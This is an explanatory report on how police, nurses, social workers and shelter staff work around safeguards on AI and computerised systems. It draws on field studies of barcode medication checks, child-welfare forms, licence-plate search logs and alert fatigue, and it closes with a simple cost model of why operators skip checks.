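# How staff work around AI safeguards in institutions

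## AI safeguards at work and the staff who apply them

Police forces, hospitals, banks, benefit offices and other institutions put safeguards around the AI systems they use. A safeguard, or guardrail, is any rule, setting or required step meant to keep a system's use safe, lawful or accurate. Most safeguards depend on an operator, a member of staff who uses or supervises the system, and operators do not always apply them as the designers intended. In Wisconsin, for example, police search a national network of AI-powered licence plate cameras run by the company Flock Safety, and the search form has a field for officers to give their reason. One officer in the city of Waukesha ran nearly 400 searches with only a full stop in that field. The police department gave the officer extra training after a reporter asked about the searches, according to Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock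 Cameras Raise Questions* (2025).

### The main safeguards and who sets them

The common safeguards fall into nine kinds. Four parties set them: the developer that trains the AI model, the vendor that sells a product, the institution that buys it, and the manager who runs the team.

| Safeguard | Example | Who usually sets it | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-tool list | Staff may use the licensed chatbot but not a personal account elsewhere | Institution | All staff |
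| Permission prompt | An AI agent stops and asks before it deletes files | Developer or vendor; a manager may adjust it | Operator at the keyboard |
| Human sign-off | A caseworker approves an AI-drafted decision before it goes out | Institution | Operator or supervisor |
| Corroboration rule | A detective needs other evidence before acting on a face-recognition match | Institution | Operator |
| Required reason | An officer states a purpose before a search | Vendor builds the field; institution decides what counts as an answer | Operator |
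| Score threshold | Claims above a set fraud score go to manual review | Vendor suggests a value; institution chooses it | Software sorts the cases; operator reviews them |
| Disclosure mark | A label tells readers that AI produced a text or image | Developer or vendor; institution for its own notices | Software, and staff who publish the material |
| Model refusal | A chatbot declines a request for dangerous instructions | Developer | The model; operator decides what to do next |
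| Logging | The system records who searched for what, and when | Vendor builds it; institution decides who reads it | Software records; manager or auditor reviews |

Several of these safeguards usually operate together, as they do in Flock Safety's licence plate network. Flock's search form prompts officers for a reason, a case number or both at each search, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Flock has since added a mandatory menu of offence types and kept the written reason as an optional field, as its *Offense Type Dropdown* explains. It also built something close to a refusal, a filter introduced in June 2025 that withholds Illinois camera data when the search terms point to a purpose Illinois law forbids, according to a company page reproduced in ACLU of Maine's *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as It Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*. The filter works on the words officers type,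 so it can fail when those words are vague or inaccurate.

Institutions also add their own rules. Beran, a journalist at the Madison outlet *Isthmus*, reports that one sheriff's office has an employee manually approve each outside request for its camera data. The Milwaukee police department cut the number of officers with access and now sends access requests up the chain of command, according to the Wisconsin Examiner. Elected politicians sometimes shape the safeguards too. In Austin, Texas, a police risk unit checks the licence plate programme every quarter against criteria drawn from a city council resolution. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* found that these checks generally worked but that some data arrived late or not at all.

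All of these safeguards rely on the event log, the time-stamped record of who did what. Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* lists the fields recorded for a police force's own searches, which include the operator's name, the plate, the reason, the case number and the time. A Flock spokesperson told The Marshall Project (2026) that nobody can change the logs afterwards, so an officer who abuses the system cannot hide it. This protects the record from tampering but does not improve what the officer entered, so if an officer typed only a full stop as the reason, the log will still show only a full stop.

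Whoever writes a safeguard can usually enforce only its form. A vendor can make a field mandatory but cannot tell whether the entry is true, and an institution can require a signature without knowing whether the signer read anything. Approved-tool lists are hard to enforce even in form, since staff can use tools the institution does not run. The Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, compares two surveys. In October 2023, mayors reported AI use in only 2 percent of cities, while in September 2024, more than half of senior-level government workers said they regularly used AI applications. The institute interprets the difference partly as growth and partly as a possible gap between official and ad hoc use. The surveys asked different people different questions nearly a year apart, so they cannot be used to measure that gap.

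### Why front-line staff keep discretion

Well before AI came into offices, political scientists were asking why written rules leave so much to the person applying them. Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, drew together research on police officers, teachers and lower-court judges in American cities. He called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who constantly deal with citizens, work with considerable independence and can greatly affect those citizens' lives.

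Their working conditions make it hard to decide each case carefully and by the rules. They are short of time, staff and information. Judges in big-city lower courts handle tens of thousands of cases a year and cannot form a full picture of each, and an officer breaking up a bar fight may have no time to find out who started it and so arrests both people. Many of these workers also face physical danger or challenges to their authority. The public makes conflicting demands on them too. It wants them to treat everyone alike but also judge each case on its merits, and some residents want them to be harsher on particular groups.

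People in this position develop what Lipsky calls simplifications, which are mental categories that make a confusing situation manageable, and routines, which are habitual ways of getting through a task. Police, for example, cannot enforce every law all the time, so they enforce only some laws, and only some of the time. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) later argued that these routines and coping devices in effect become the policy, because they are what citizens encounter. A legislature may require individual attention for each claimant, but if caseworkers with huge caseloads sort claimants into types, that sorting becomes the policy.

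Adding rules does not remove the need for judgment. Staff still have to decide whether a rule fits the facts of a case, and because cases are unpredictable, some will fit badly. When following every rule would take longer than the shift, staff also have to decide, usually alone, which rules to set aside. The citizens affected have little influence over these decisions. Lipsky points out that most of them did not choose to deal with the institution, and that staff care less about their opinions than about those of colleagues and superiors.

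Lipsky warned that his theory describes general tendencies, with exceptions in every occupation. It gives good grounds to expect that operators will find shortcuts through a demanding safeguard when time is short, but no estimate of how often. Lipsky also wrote specifically about public services, and a bank's fraud team or a private hospital shares only some of the conditions he describes.

One serious reply is that computers take the discretion away. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how this happened in the Dutch system of student grants. Officials there once had enormous leeway. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The department introduced computers in the mid-1960s, at first to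 store data and print letters, but automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s an official could do little but accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Speeding fines went through the same change, from officers who could let a driver off with a warning to roadside cameras and automatic bills. In their account, discretion moved to the people who design the system. Designers choose how to define vague legal terms and turn statutes into decision trees, and those choices bind every later case. The designers of the grants system turned its rules on travel expenses into an algorithm,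 but an administrative court rejected their interpretation of the law.

The argument is strongest for the large, centralised agencies that Bovens and Zouridis wrote about, which handle thousands of routine cases under if/then laws. They left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way. In those jobs, AI output still goes to a person who has to act on it. The closest precedent for human sign-off on AI is probably the grants office of the early 1980s, where the computer made the assessment and an official remained formally responsible for it.

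Both accounts can be right about the same system, since the designer decides that the search form will have a reason field and the officer decides what goes in it. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) similarly argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution. Their paper is conceptual, with illustrative cases that include SALER, a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that flags possible irregularities in public purchasing and leaves civil servants free to interpret or override its alerts. They also cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar of subsidy allocation in the Netherlands, where the computer system recorded what staff decided but not how much discretion they had used. Supervisors who rely on logs alone to oversee operators would face the same limitation.

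### Workarounds and other departures from the rules

An informal way past an obstacle at work is usually called a workaround. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, drew on more than 300 articles on the subject to build a general account. He defines a workaround as a goal-driven change to an existing way of working that people make to get past something they see as blocking a goal. The obstacle may be a broken scanner, a rule or a manager's expectation, and the goal may belong to the organisation or to the individual. A workaround requires an established process or policy, a goal, an obstacle that somebody might want to bypass, and the ability to devise and carry out a way round it.

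Alter's definition is wider than most. In *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) found that researchers have sometimes used the word for different things, so estimates of how common workarounds are may not be comparable across studies.

Gaming an AI safeguard means meeting the letter of a requirement, or shaping the data entered, to get a wanted result while defeating the requirement's purpose. Alter cites call-centre staff in insurance sales who type in dummy data because their software requires customer details before it will show a price. Typing a full stop in the reason field is another example.

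Selective application means following a safeguard or an AI recommendation in some cases and not in others, on grounds the policy does not recognise. A benefits officer might act on a fraud score when the claimant seems evasive but ignore the same score when the claimant seems pleasant. An override, by contrast, is a recorded decision to depart from what a system recommends or requires. Many institutions want overrides, because the person is there to catch the system's mistakes. Detecting selective application requires a series of cases, since a single override does not show that the officer acted on grounds the policy rules out.

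Rubber-stamping means approving an output or action without examining it. The habit predates AI and is not limited to any one tool. Wisconsin Examiner's *Police Misuse of Flock Surveillance Becoming Statewide Issue* (2026) reports that a Kenosha County sheriff's deputy under investigation for misusing plate searches told investigators he often signed off on policy updates without reading them.

Some departures from procedure are not workarounds. In an authorised exception, someone with the power to waive the rule has waived it, ideally on the record. A workaround can also become official procedure if the institution notices it, decides that it is better than the current procedure and adopts it, as *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* describes. Honest errors are not workarounds either. An officer who mistypes a case number has not adapted anything to reach a goal, and Alter excludes such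 slips for that reason.

Misuse for private gain is harder to classify. Alter's definition of a workaround covers personal goals and allows for fraudulent workarounds, although he admits that the line is sometimes unclear. In his view, a technician who records his own mistake as "customer error" is simply lying. For anyone monitoring AI use, a narrower definition is more practical. It counts only ways of getting the work done as workarounds and leaves private misuse to discipline or the courts. The distinction matters because the two call for different remedies. A cumbersome form may need a redesign, for example, but a redesign will not stop an officer who is stalking someone.

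An officer's abusive searches can look identical in the log to those of colleagues who were merely in a hurry, because both may give the same vague reason. Prosecutors accused a Milwaukee officer of using Flock 179 times to track two people, one of them a romantic partner. He gave the reason as "investigation", which the Wisconsin Examiner found was the most common entry among the state's police in the first half of 2025. FOX6's *Flock out, Axon in* reports that he resigned and was later convicted. FOX6 reporters have identified at least 170 officers across the country accused of abusing Flock data.

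### What the EU AI Act asks of operators

Some of these safeguards are also becoming legal duties. The European Union's AI Act relies on operators in two articles on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires deployers, the institutions that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor how the system runs and keep its logs.

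Neither set of duties applies yet. For stand-alone high-risk systems, they were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and moved the date to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). The law also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, by 12 months to 2 August 2028 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide). A European employer that makes a recruiter sign off an AI ranking of job applicants in December 2026 is therefore acting on its own policy or on some other law.

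Two lighter duties do apply. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate these systems. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) states that this second duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that enter the market on or after that day, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones.

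## What field studies found about workarounds before AI

Nurses and social workers worked with computerised safeguards long before their workplaces adopted AI. Hospitals required staff to scan barcodes and explain overrides, and governments introduced case-management systems with compulsory forms and deadlines. Researchers have followed these staff through their shifts, sometimes for months, and recorded what they did when a safeguard got in the way. These checks have much in common with the human sign-off, required reasons and permission prompts used with AI, although we cannot predict exactly how staff will treat an AI agent from a study of barcode scanners.

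### Barcode checks in hospitals

A nurse giving a drug is usually the last person who can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. Barcode medication administration adds a computer check at that point. The nurse scans one barcode on the drug package and another on the patient's wristband, and the software compares both with the prescription to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. If something does not match, the system alerts the nurse, who either corrects the problem or overrides the alert and records a reason.

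Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied this check at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in a formal analysis of how the process could fail, and read a month of override records from four of the hospitals. Each method alone would have revealed only some of the workarounds.

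Researchers found 15 types of workaround that nurses used when giving drugs. Seven involved skipping a step, such as giving a drug without scanning it or having a second nurse approve a high-risk drug without looking at it. In one type, nurses did a step out of order, recording a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. The other seven involved changing or adding a step. For example, nurses carried several patients' drugs on one cart, scanned one package twice instead of scanning two packages, or muted the alarm to avoid disturbing patients.

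Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 types of causes for workarounds. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms. The pharmacy might send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only a single 40 mg one. On some packages, a label reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode. A few causes were staff beliefs, such as trusting the scanner so much that they stopped reading the drug's name and dose themselves. The researchers found no malicious workarounds. They also found that a single workaround could have many causes. They linked giving a drug without scanning it to 19 of the 31, so fixing the batteries alone would still leave many drugs unscanned.

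According to the override records, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they charted and 4.2% of the patients. Koppel and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure how common workarounds are, because an override is the official way to proceed when a barcode will not scan and may be proper. For 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides, staff reported only that the barcode would not scan, without specifying whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

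### How a copied barcode leaves a correct record

Some workarounds never produce an override. Koppel and colleagues found extra copies of patients' barcodes on computer carts, doorjambs, supply cupboards and clipboards, and on nurses' belt rings and sleeves. The copies save time because nurses can complete the required scans without taking the equipment to the bedside.

The nurse is meant to take the drug to the bed, scan the package and then scan the patient's wristband. The wristband's barcode holds a number that identifies one patient. The software looks up that patient's prescriptions and records a match if the drug is among them. This protects the patient only because the patient is wearing the wristband, so scanning it also confirms who is in the bed.

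A copy on the doorjamb has the same number. When the nurse scans the copy and the drug package in the corridor, the software again finds the drug among that patient's prescriptions and records a match. The nurse then goes in and gives the drug to whoever is in the bed, usually the right person. But if two patients have swapped beds, or the nurse walks into the wrong room, the wrong patient gets the drug and no alert sounds, because the drug still matches the scanned number.

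The resulting entry looks the same as one made at the bedside, with a correct patient, a correct drug and a successful scan. There was no alert to override, so the workaround is missing from the override figures too. Unreadable or missing wristbands accounted for 3,631 of the 6,035 patient overrides in the hospitals' records. A ward where nurses report such wristbands will have more overrides than one where they have taped copies to the doors, so the more honest ward can look worse.

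### How often nurses worked around the scanner

For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues had three trained pharmacy students accompany 272 nurses on their rounds in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the observers were recording. The students saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 medication administrations (62.7%). Procedural workarounds, such as not scanning at all, were the most common.

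Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. When each nurse had six or more patients, the odds of a workaround (the chance that one happens divided by the chance that it does not) were 5.6 times as high as when each nurse had five or fewer. The odds were also 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the early morning round. A nurse's experience made no significant difference. These findings fit Lipsky's account of staff who take shortcuts because they are short of time, but the size of the workload effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8). The average number of patients per nurse also ranged from four to seven across the hospitals, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the effect.

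Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) examined the causes more closely in a smaller Norwegian study, *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*. They watched 44 nurses give 884 medications to 213 patients on two wards of one hospital. The nurses scanned 71% of the medications and 80% of the wristbands. Most of the unscanned medications had no barcode. Only 688 of the 884 had one, and the nurses scanned 91% of those. Nurses on the previous shift had usually put the drugs in the patients' drawers, sometimes without a barcode label. Nurses missed wristbands because the scanner was wired to a laptop on a bulky cart, which they often left in the hallway when they had only one or two drugs to give.

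Some of the Norwegian nurses said they were using the scanner because someone was watching, so nurses probably scanned less often at other times. The hospital could not easily check, because its system provided no override logs or scanning statistics.

The check was still worth having. Scanning stopped a wrongly dispensed drug from reaching 11 of the 213 patients. At the four East Coast hospitals Koppel studied, staff apparently changed course in response to 23,828 mismatch alerts in one year. An earlier analysis of the Dutch observations by van der Veen and colleagues found that workarounds were associated with medication errors, so nurses who skipped the scan were giving up protection even when they had a good reason.

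### Deadlines and forms in England's Integrated Children's System

The Integrated Children's System, a national computer system for child welfare work in England and Wales, shaped a social worker's whole week. It was meant to ensure that social workers followed every step of a standard assessment and left a record that auditors could inspect. When someone reported a concern about a child, the department had one day to decide how to respond. If it decided on an initial assessment, staff had seven days to see the child and complete the assessment.

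*The Chiasmus of Design*, by Wastell, White and Broadhurst, reports on fieldwork that began in 2007 with 15 assessment teams in five local authorities. The researchers spent about 240 days observing the teams and reading files, and held 60 interviews and 10 focus groups. They estimate that a typical department had to process about 300 referrals a month. Time limits on cases still applied when teachers were away for the school holidays or a health visitor was on sick leave. In one authority, a traffic-light display showed staff how much time they had left on each case.

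Some social workers met the target on the system by logging an assessment as complete on time, but kept the case open for "review" while they went on gathering information. Wastell and colleagues regarded this as one of the safer adaptations, because it gave staff time to find out whether the child was all right.

Another workaround affected the form itself, which typically ran to ten pages and had more than twenty free-text boxes. Social workers in all five authorities filled in the referral at the front and the outcome at the back but skipped the middle, which was meant for details about the child. Staff called this "front and back-ing". Because every child in a family needed a separate record, they also copied text from one record to another. One social worker described writing about "the children" in the plural so that the same account would fit them all. When the researchers read 65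 children's records in one authority, they found it very difficult to form a picture of any child or family.

The form also included the question "has the child been seen?" In a clear case of gaming, one manager pointed out to a social worker that the question did not specify by whom, so the answer could be "yes" if a teacher had seen the child. The social worker could then explain this elsewhere on the form. The social worker objected, asking what the point of an assessment was without seeing the children.

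The most worrying shortcuts came before an assessment had begun. A team leader with 50 new contacts to clear by the end of the day said that the team was "looking to close cases not open them". Teams developed rules of thumb, which are examples of what Lipsky called simplifications. They routinely treated anonymous reports as malicious. The researchers heard that staff closed cases involving children over 13 because they assumed these children must be quite resilient. One authority sent parents a letter after the first and second reports of domestic violence and visited only after the third. The files also showed that children commonly went through several initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before the department took the case on.

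Managers were often involved. Some supervised closely to catch mistakes, and some taught new recruits "local methods" for getting the best out of the system. Others pressed staff to finish. One wanted an assessment closed before a health visitor had called back, saying that the outcome would not change, but the social worker refused to sign it. In cases like these, an institution cannot rely on the supervisor to detect the workaround, because the supervisor may have suggested it.

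The system also locked each entry after 24 hours, and staff needed special permission to change it after that. As with Flock's search logs, this did not make the record accurate. It also kept honest mistakes in place, because staff in a hurry rarely thought better wording was worth asking permission for.

Wastell, White and colleagues (2010), in *Children's services in the iron cage of performance management*, call this kind of outward compliance "Švejkism", after the anti-hero of Jaroslav Hašek's satirical novel about a soldier. Staff obey the letter of the organisation's rules without any real commitment to them. The researchers also found clear signs that social workers had lost discretion. The two findings are compatible because social workers no longer had much say over the deadline or the layout of the form, but still decided what to type into it.

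Wastell, White and Broadhurst say their argument is polemical, and they concentrated on teams under pressure. Teams with fewer referrals and better resources relied less on risky shortcuts. They don't count how often staff used each shortcut, so the study is much better evidence of which shortcuts staff took than of how common they were.

The problems continued after the system's early years. In 2013 and 2014, Sarwar and Harris interviewed staff in three English authorities that had all used the system for years, for *Children's services in the age of information technology*. A service manager admitted never approving the documents staff sent for approval, because there was no time to read everything and the team seemed trustworthy. A senior practitioner in a different authority assumed that the manager had read and agreed with everything in the system, and said "that responsibility is off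 my back now". If both attitudes exist in one office, the manager and the practitioner may each rely on the other to check documents that neither is checking.

Sarwar and Harris also spoke to a social worker who had emailed case documents home to work on with a personal computer, knowing they could be sacked for it. But reactions to the system were mixed. Another social worker liked being told exactly what to do because it made a heavy workload easier to manage.

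### Mandated data systems in Canada

Ontario's child welfare system has a similar history. The jury at the inquest into the death of Jeffrey Baldwin, a child who had suffered chronic starvation, called on the province to put all its children's aid societies on one case-management system. The province hoped that the system, the Child Protection Information Network (CPIN), would let staff share files within and between agencies.

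*Data Justice for Youth in Care* (Nichols, 2023) reports interviews with 21 managers and directors at the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, who found the Child Protection Information Network (CPIN) hard to use. The annual audits measured whether staff had completed each task on time, but not the overall quality of the service or what happened to the children. Managers also wanted to know whether their efforts on equity and diversity were working, and they could not find out from CPIN. They therefore built parallel processes, often in Excel.

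This workaround creates a second record alongside the official system, CPIN, but puts nothing false into CPIN itself. An auditor who opens only CPIN will miss the information that managers use to run the service. Nichols had interviewed only senior staff at that stage, so the report cannot show how caseworkers filled in the system from day to day.

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, interviewed 31 staff and observed 21 for around 60 hours across eight homelessness service providers in Toronto. Staff record each client's details in a shared city database, which helps them find the person a suitable shelter bed and helps the city plan its services. When shelter workers forgot to ask a question at intake, some went back to the client and asked it, while others recorded that the client had not provided an answer. Anyone reading the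 database later would think the client had declined to answer.

Working conditions explained many of the gaps. At two of the six shelters the researchers visited, staff took details on paper and typed them up afterwards. Clients kept interrupting the typing to ask for their medication or to do laundry. Some paper forms were out of date and lacked questions that the database required. One shelter, run by a partner organisation, kept its detailed notes in its own software and entered less in the city's.

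Staff made some inaccurate entries by following the rules. One client arrived at a shelter straight from hospital, visibly weak and struggling on the stairs, but told staff that there were no medical issues, and they recorded that. The city trains staff to write down what clients say, out of respect for the client's right to decide what to share. They also wanted to finish the intake so that the client could lie down. A housing worker could ask again later. The staff were neither careless nor gaming the system, though an outsider comparing the record with the client's condition might suspect one or the other.

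Moon and colleagues note that cities increasingly use records like these to build AI models that predict who will become homeless, and that developers may treat each entry as a fact about the client. If "no answer" sometimes means that a worker was busy, the model learns partly from the staff's working conditions.

### Causes in the work and in the team

In all these settings, most of the causes researchers identified lie in the work or in the design of the system. Koppel and colleagues linked each of the 15 workarounds they identified to organisational and technological causes, and concluded that repeating the rules or adding more might not help. Some of this evidence comes from staff explaining their own behaviour, and people who skip a step have a motive to blame the equipment. But direct observations largely support their explanations, such as that a barcode was missing and so could not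 be scanned.

A team's habits may also affect how many of its members work around a poorly designed safeguard. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study that compared hospital wards with high and low use of barcode scanning. Nurses on both kinds of ward described the same barriers, which suggests that team culture and accountability explained much of the difference in use.

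Involving staff in a tool's design may not end their resistance either. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025) describes a data tool developed with staff at a large shelter in Calgary. A committee there used it when deciding what to do about clients the shelter had temporarily barred for misconduct. Staff still seemed reluctant to let a data system make decisions about vulnerable people. The tool was meant only to inform their discussion, so this reluctance was not a workaround. But it suggests that some resistance comes from how staff understand their job, and that a better interface would not remove it.

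### Workarounds that protect people

Staff sometimes depart from procedure because following it would harm the person they are helping. *The Chiasmus of Design* gives the example of cases kept open after the deadline. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* reports similar departures by hospital nurses. Some gave fluids before anyone had prescribed them, because no doctor was available. Others noticed an inaccurate prescription and gave the corrected version without first getting the order changed.

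One nurse, with the same good intentions as the others, took the same kind of shortcut after mistaking a correct but unusual prescription for an error. A hospital that tolerates such corrections will get bad ones along with the good, but forbidding them may leave patients waiting for a doctor. It is usually better to give staff a quick, official way to raise the problem, so that somebody else can check the correction.

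Helpful workarounds also tend to stay secret. Wastell and colleagues note that those in children's services could continue only if inspectors did not detect them. Managers therefore see a system that appears to work as designed and have little reason to change the deadline that made the workaround necessary. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of the research, includes a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. Reports meant to reveal problems would then give a misleadingly good impression.

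### What small samples cannot show

These studies are strong evidence that particular workarounds exist and good evidence of how they work, but weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, for example, covered 16 hospital trusts in England. Observers found at least one departure from local policy in 47.9% of 2,008 infusions. The rate ranged from 9.9% to 100% across trusts, so a researcher who visited only one could have concluded that departures were rare or universal.

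Some of this variation comes from the rules themselves. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the protocol for the Dutch barcode study, reports that in some hospitals short-stay surgical patients did not wear wristbands, and staff attached the wristbands to the medication cart. The protocol describes this as a variation in procedure. In Koppel's hospitals, a patient's barcode on a cart was a workaround. The risk to the patient is much the same in both places, but a study that measures behaviour against local rules may count only the second as a workaround.

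How researchers gain access also matters. Sarwar and Harris contacted ten local authorities, and only four agreed to take part. Moon and colleagues interviewed and observed shelter workers in Toronto, some of whom were found by supervisors. *Workarounds to Mandated Data Practices* (2026), which covers child welfare and homelessness organisations in Canada, combined observation with focus groups of 25 participants. Researchers choose samples like these for what the participants know, so the samples can't show what percentage of a whole profession uses workarounds.

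Social workers in all five authorities had taken to skipping the middle of the assessment form, apparently without anyone telling them to. Because this happened at every site, other institutions that combine a long form with a short deadline should expect something similar from their own staff. They will have to read a sample of their own forms to learn how often it happens.

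## Why staff skip a safeguard and how the habit spreads

Most of the nurses and social workers in these field studies had a practical reason for skipping a step, such as a missing barcode or a deadline. Doing the step was an immediate burden, and they usually saw no consequences for themselves if they skipped it. A simple model of one decision makes this trade-off explicit and helps explain how one person's shortcut becomes a team's routine.

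### A model of one decision

Suppose an operator has to decide whether to carry out a check. In the model, the operator skips it when:

C > (p × H) + (q × F)

- C is the cost of doing the check, in time or missed targets.
- p is the chance that the check matters, meaning that the case is bad and a careful look would reveal it.
- H is the harm the operator expects if a bad case gets through.
- q is the chance that someone catches the operator skipping.
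- F is the penalty that would follow.

The model is illustrative, and real operators do not do this calculation. Every term is the operator's own estimate, in a common unit such as seconds of work, and these estimates can be badly wrong.

*Rule Breaking in Organizations*, Gill's review of 254 publications, traces this reasoning to the economist Gary Becker, who assumed in 1968 that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time another way. Becker's remedy was to make punishment more severe. Gill also reports an objection from criminologists, who doubt that people's beliefs about the risk of punishment closely follow the real risk. If a hospital doubles its audits without telling anyone, for example, the nurses' estimate of that risk stays the same. People may respond more to punishments they know about. One study in the review found that people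 with social ties to severely punished offenders were less likely to break rules.

The operator's estimate of H can also be far below the real harm, because the client usually bears most of it. A benefits officer who wrongly stops a payment, for example, may never learn what happened to the claimant. The estimate falls further when the harm is delayed. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007) found that road-maintenance crews underestimated some known risks because the harm came later.

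### Why most alerts can be false

The value of p depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose an AI system screens benefit claims, and 1 claim in 500 is fraudulent. The system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent and 99,800 are honest, so the system flags 180 fraudulent claims and 4,990 honest ones. Only about 3.5% of its 5,170 alerts are true. Honest claims are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

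An officer who receives 60 alerts a day and spends 90 seconds on each spends 90 minutes a day on them. On average, two of the 60 are true, so an officer who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 96% of the time.

These figures can go into the model, along with some invented ones for how the officer weighs a missed fraud and the risk of being caught. Suppose the officer considers a missed fraud as bad as 30 minutes of extra work (1,800 seconds). The officer also thinks each skipped check has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being discovered, and that the penalty would be as bad as losing an eight-hour day (28,800 seconds). The right-hand side is then about 63 + 14, or 77 seconds. The check takes 90 seconds, so the officer skips it.

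Doubling the chance of discovery would raise the total to about 92 seconds, just enough to make the officer do the check. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it much further, to nearly 290 seconds, because about 15% of alerts would then be true. The officer would also receive about 14 alerts a day instead of 60. By contrast, if the system caught every fraudulent claim but still flagged 5% of the honest ones, only 3.9% of its alerts would be true.

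Designers cannot always reduce false alarms without missing more bad cases. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a systematic review, describes this as a signal-detection problem. When designers make a system more sensitive to catch more bad cases, it often flags more good ones too. An institution therefore has to decide how many missed cases it will accept in return for alerts that staff will read.

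### What clinicians do with drug alerts

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for years. Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may interact with another drug or trigger an allergy, and doctors often override the warning. When people receive too many alerts of little use, they pay less attention to them, which researchers call alert fatigue.

Clinicians override up to 90% of drug-interaction alerts, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. It warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could have prevented harm. Many hospitals have lower override rates.

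A high override rate may reflect irrelevant alerts rather than careless clinicians. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts in one system were correct in content, but many were not relevant to the patient. A warning that two drugs interact may be accurate but useless to a doctor who is already monitoring the patient for that interaction. However, a doctor who is used to irrelevant warnings may dismiss a relevant one without reading it.

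The way an alert interrupts work also seems to matter. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a specialty hospital that used three levels of alert. The system intercepted the prescription after 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The hospital assigned different kinds of problem to each level, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the level. But only 517 of the 52,146 reminders led to an interception, and someone still had to get past each of the rest.

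Doctors can also be selective about which alerts they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of them. The rate was lower for patients with the slowest metabolism (30%) than for those with an intermediate rate (39%). Doctors overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had been prescribed this type of drug before, compared with about 4% for everyone else. Perhaps they assumed that a patient who had taken the drug before could safely take it again, although an earlier course without trouble does not remove the risk. Override rates also ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, so an average for the whole institution would hide these differences.

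### What the model leaves out

Someone who has dismissed thousands of alerts may dismiss the next one without making a decision. Gill describes research by Derfler-Rozin, Moore and Staats, who argue that people often break rules automatically, without comparing costs and benefits. They found that giving people more varied tasks made them think more deliberately and break fewer rules. On this evidence, an institution might reduce skipping by rotating staff between tasks, without changing the check or the penalty.

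Professional identity also matters. Hale and Borys, in *Working to rule, or working safely*, contrast two views of safety rules. In one, managers may see rules as fixed limits on what staff can do, and violations as bad behaviour to suppress. In the other, rules grow out of local practice, and operators are experts who adapt them. A radiologist with 20 years of experience who has to justify every disagreement with an AI system may object to the demand itself, even if it takes little time.

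Staff also break rules out of loyalty to the people they serve. Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018), in *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, found that community pharmacy staff departed from procedures to protect patients as well as to save time. In the model, a rule that harms the client gives the operator a reason to skip it that is unrelated to C. Loyalty to colleagues can have a similar effect. Gill cites research in which workers who refused to go along with their group's rule-breaking risked exclusion and a loss of reputation.

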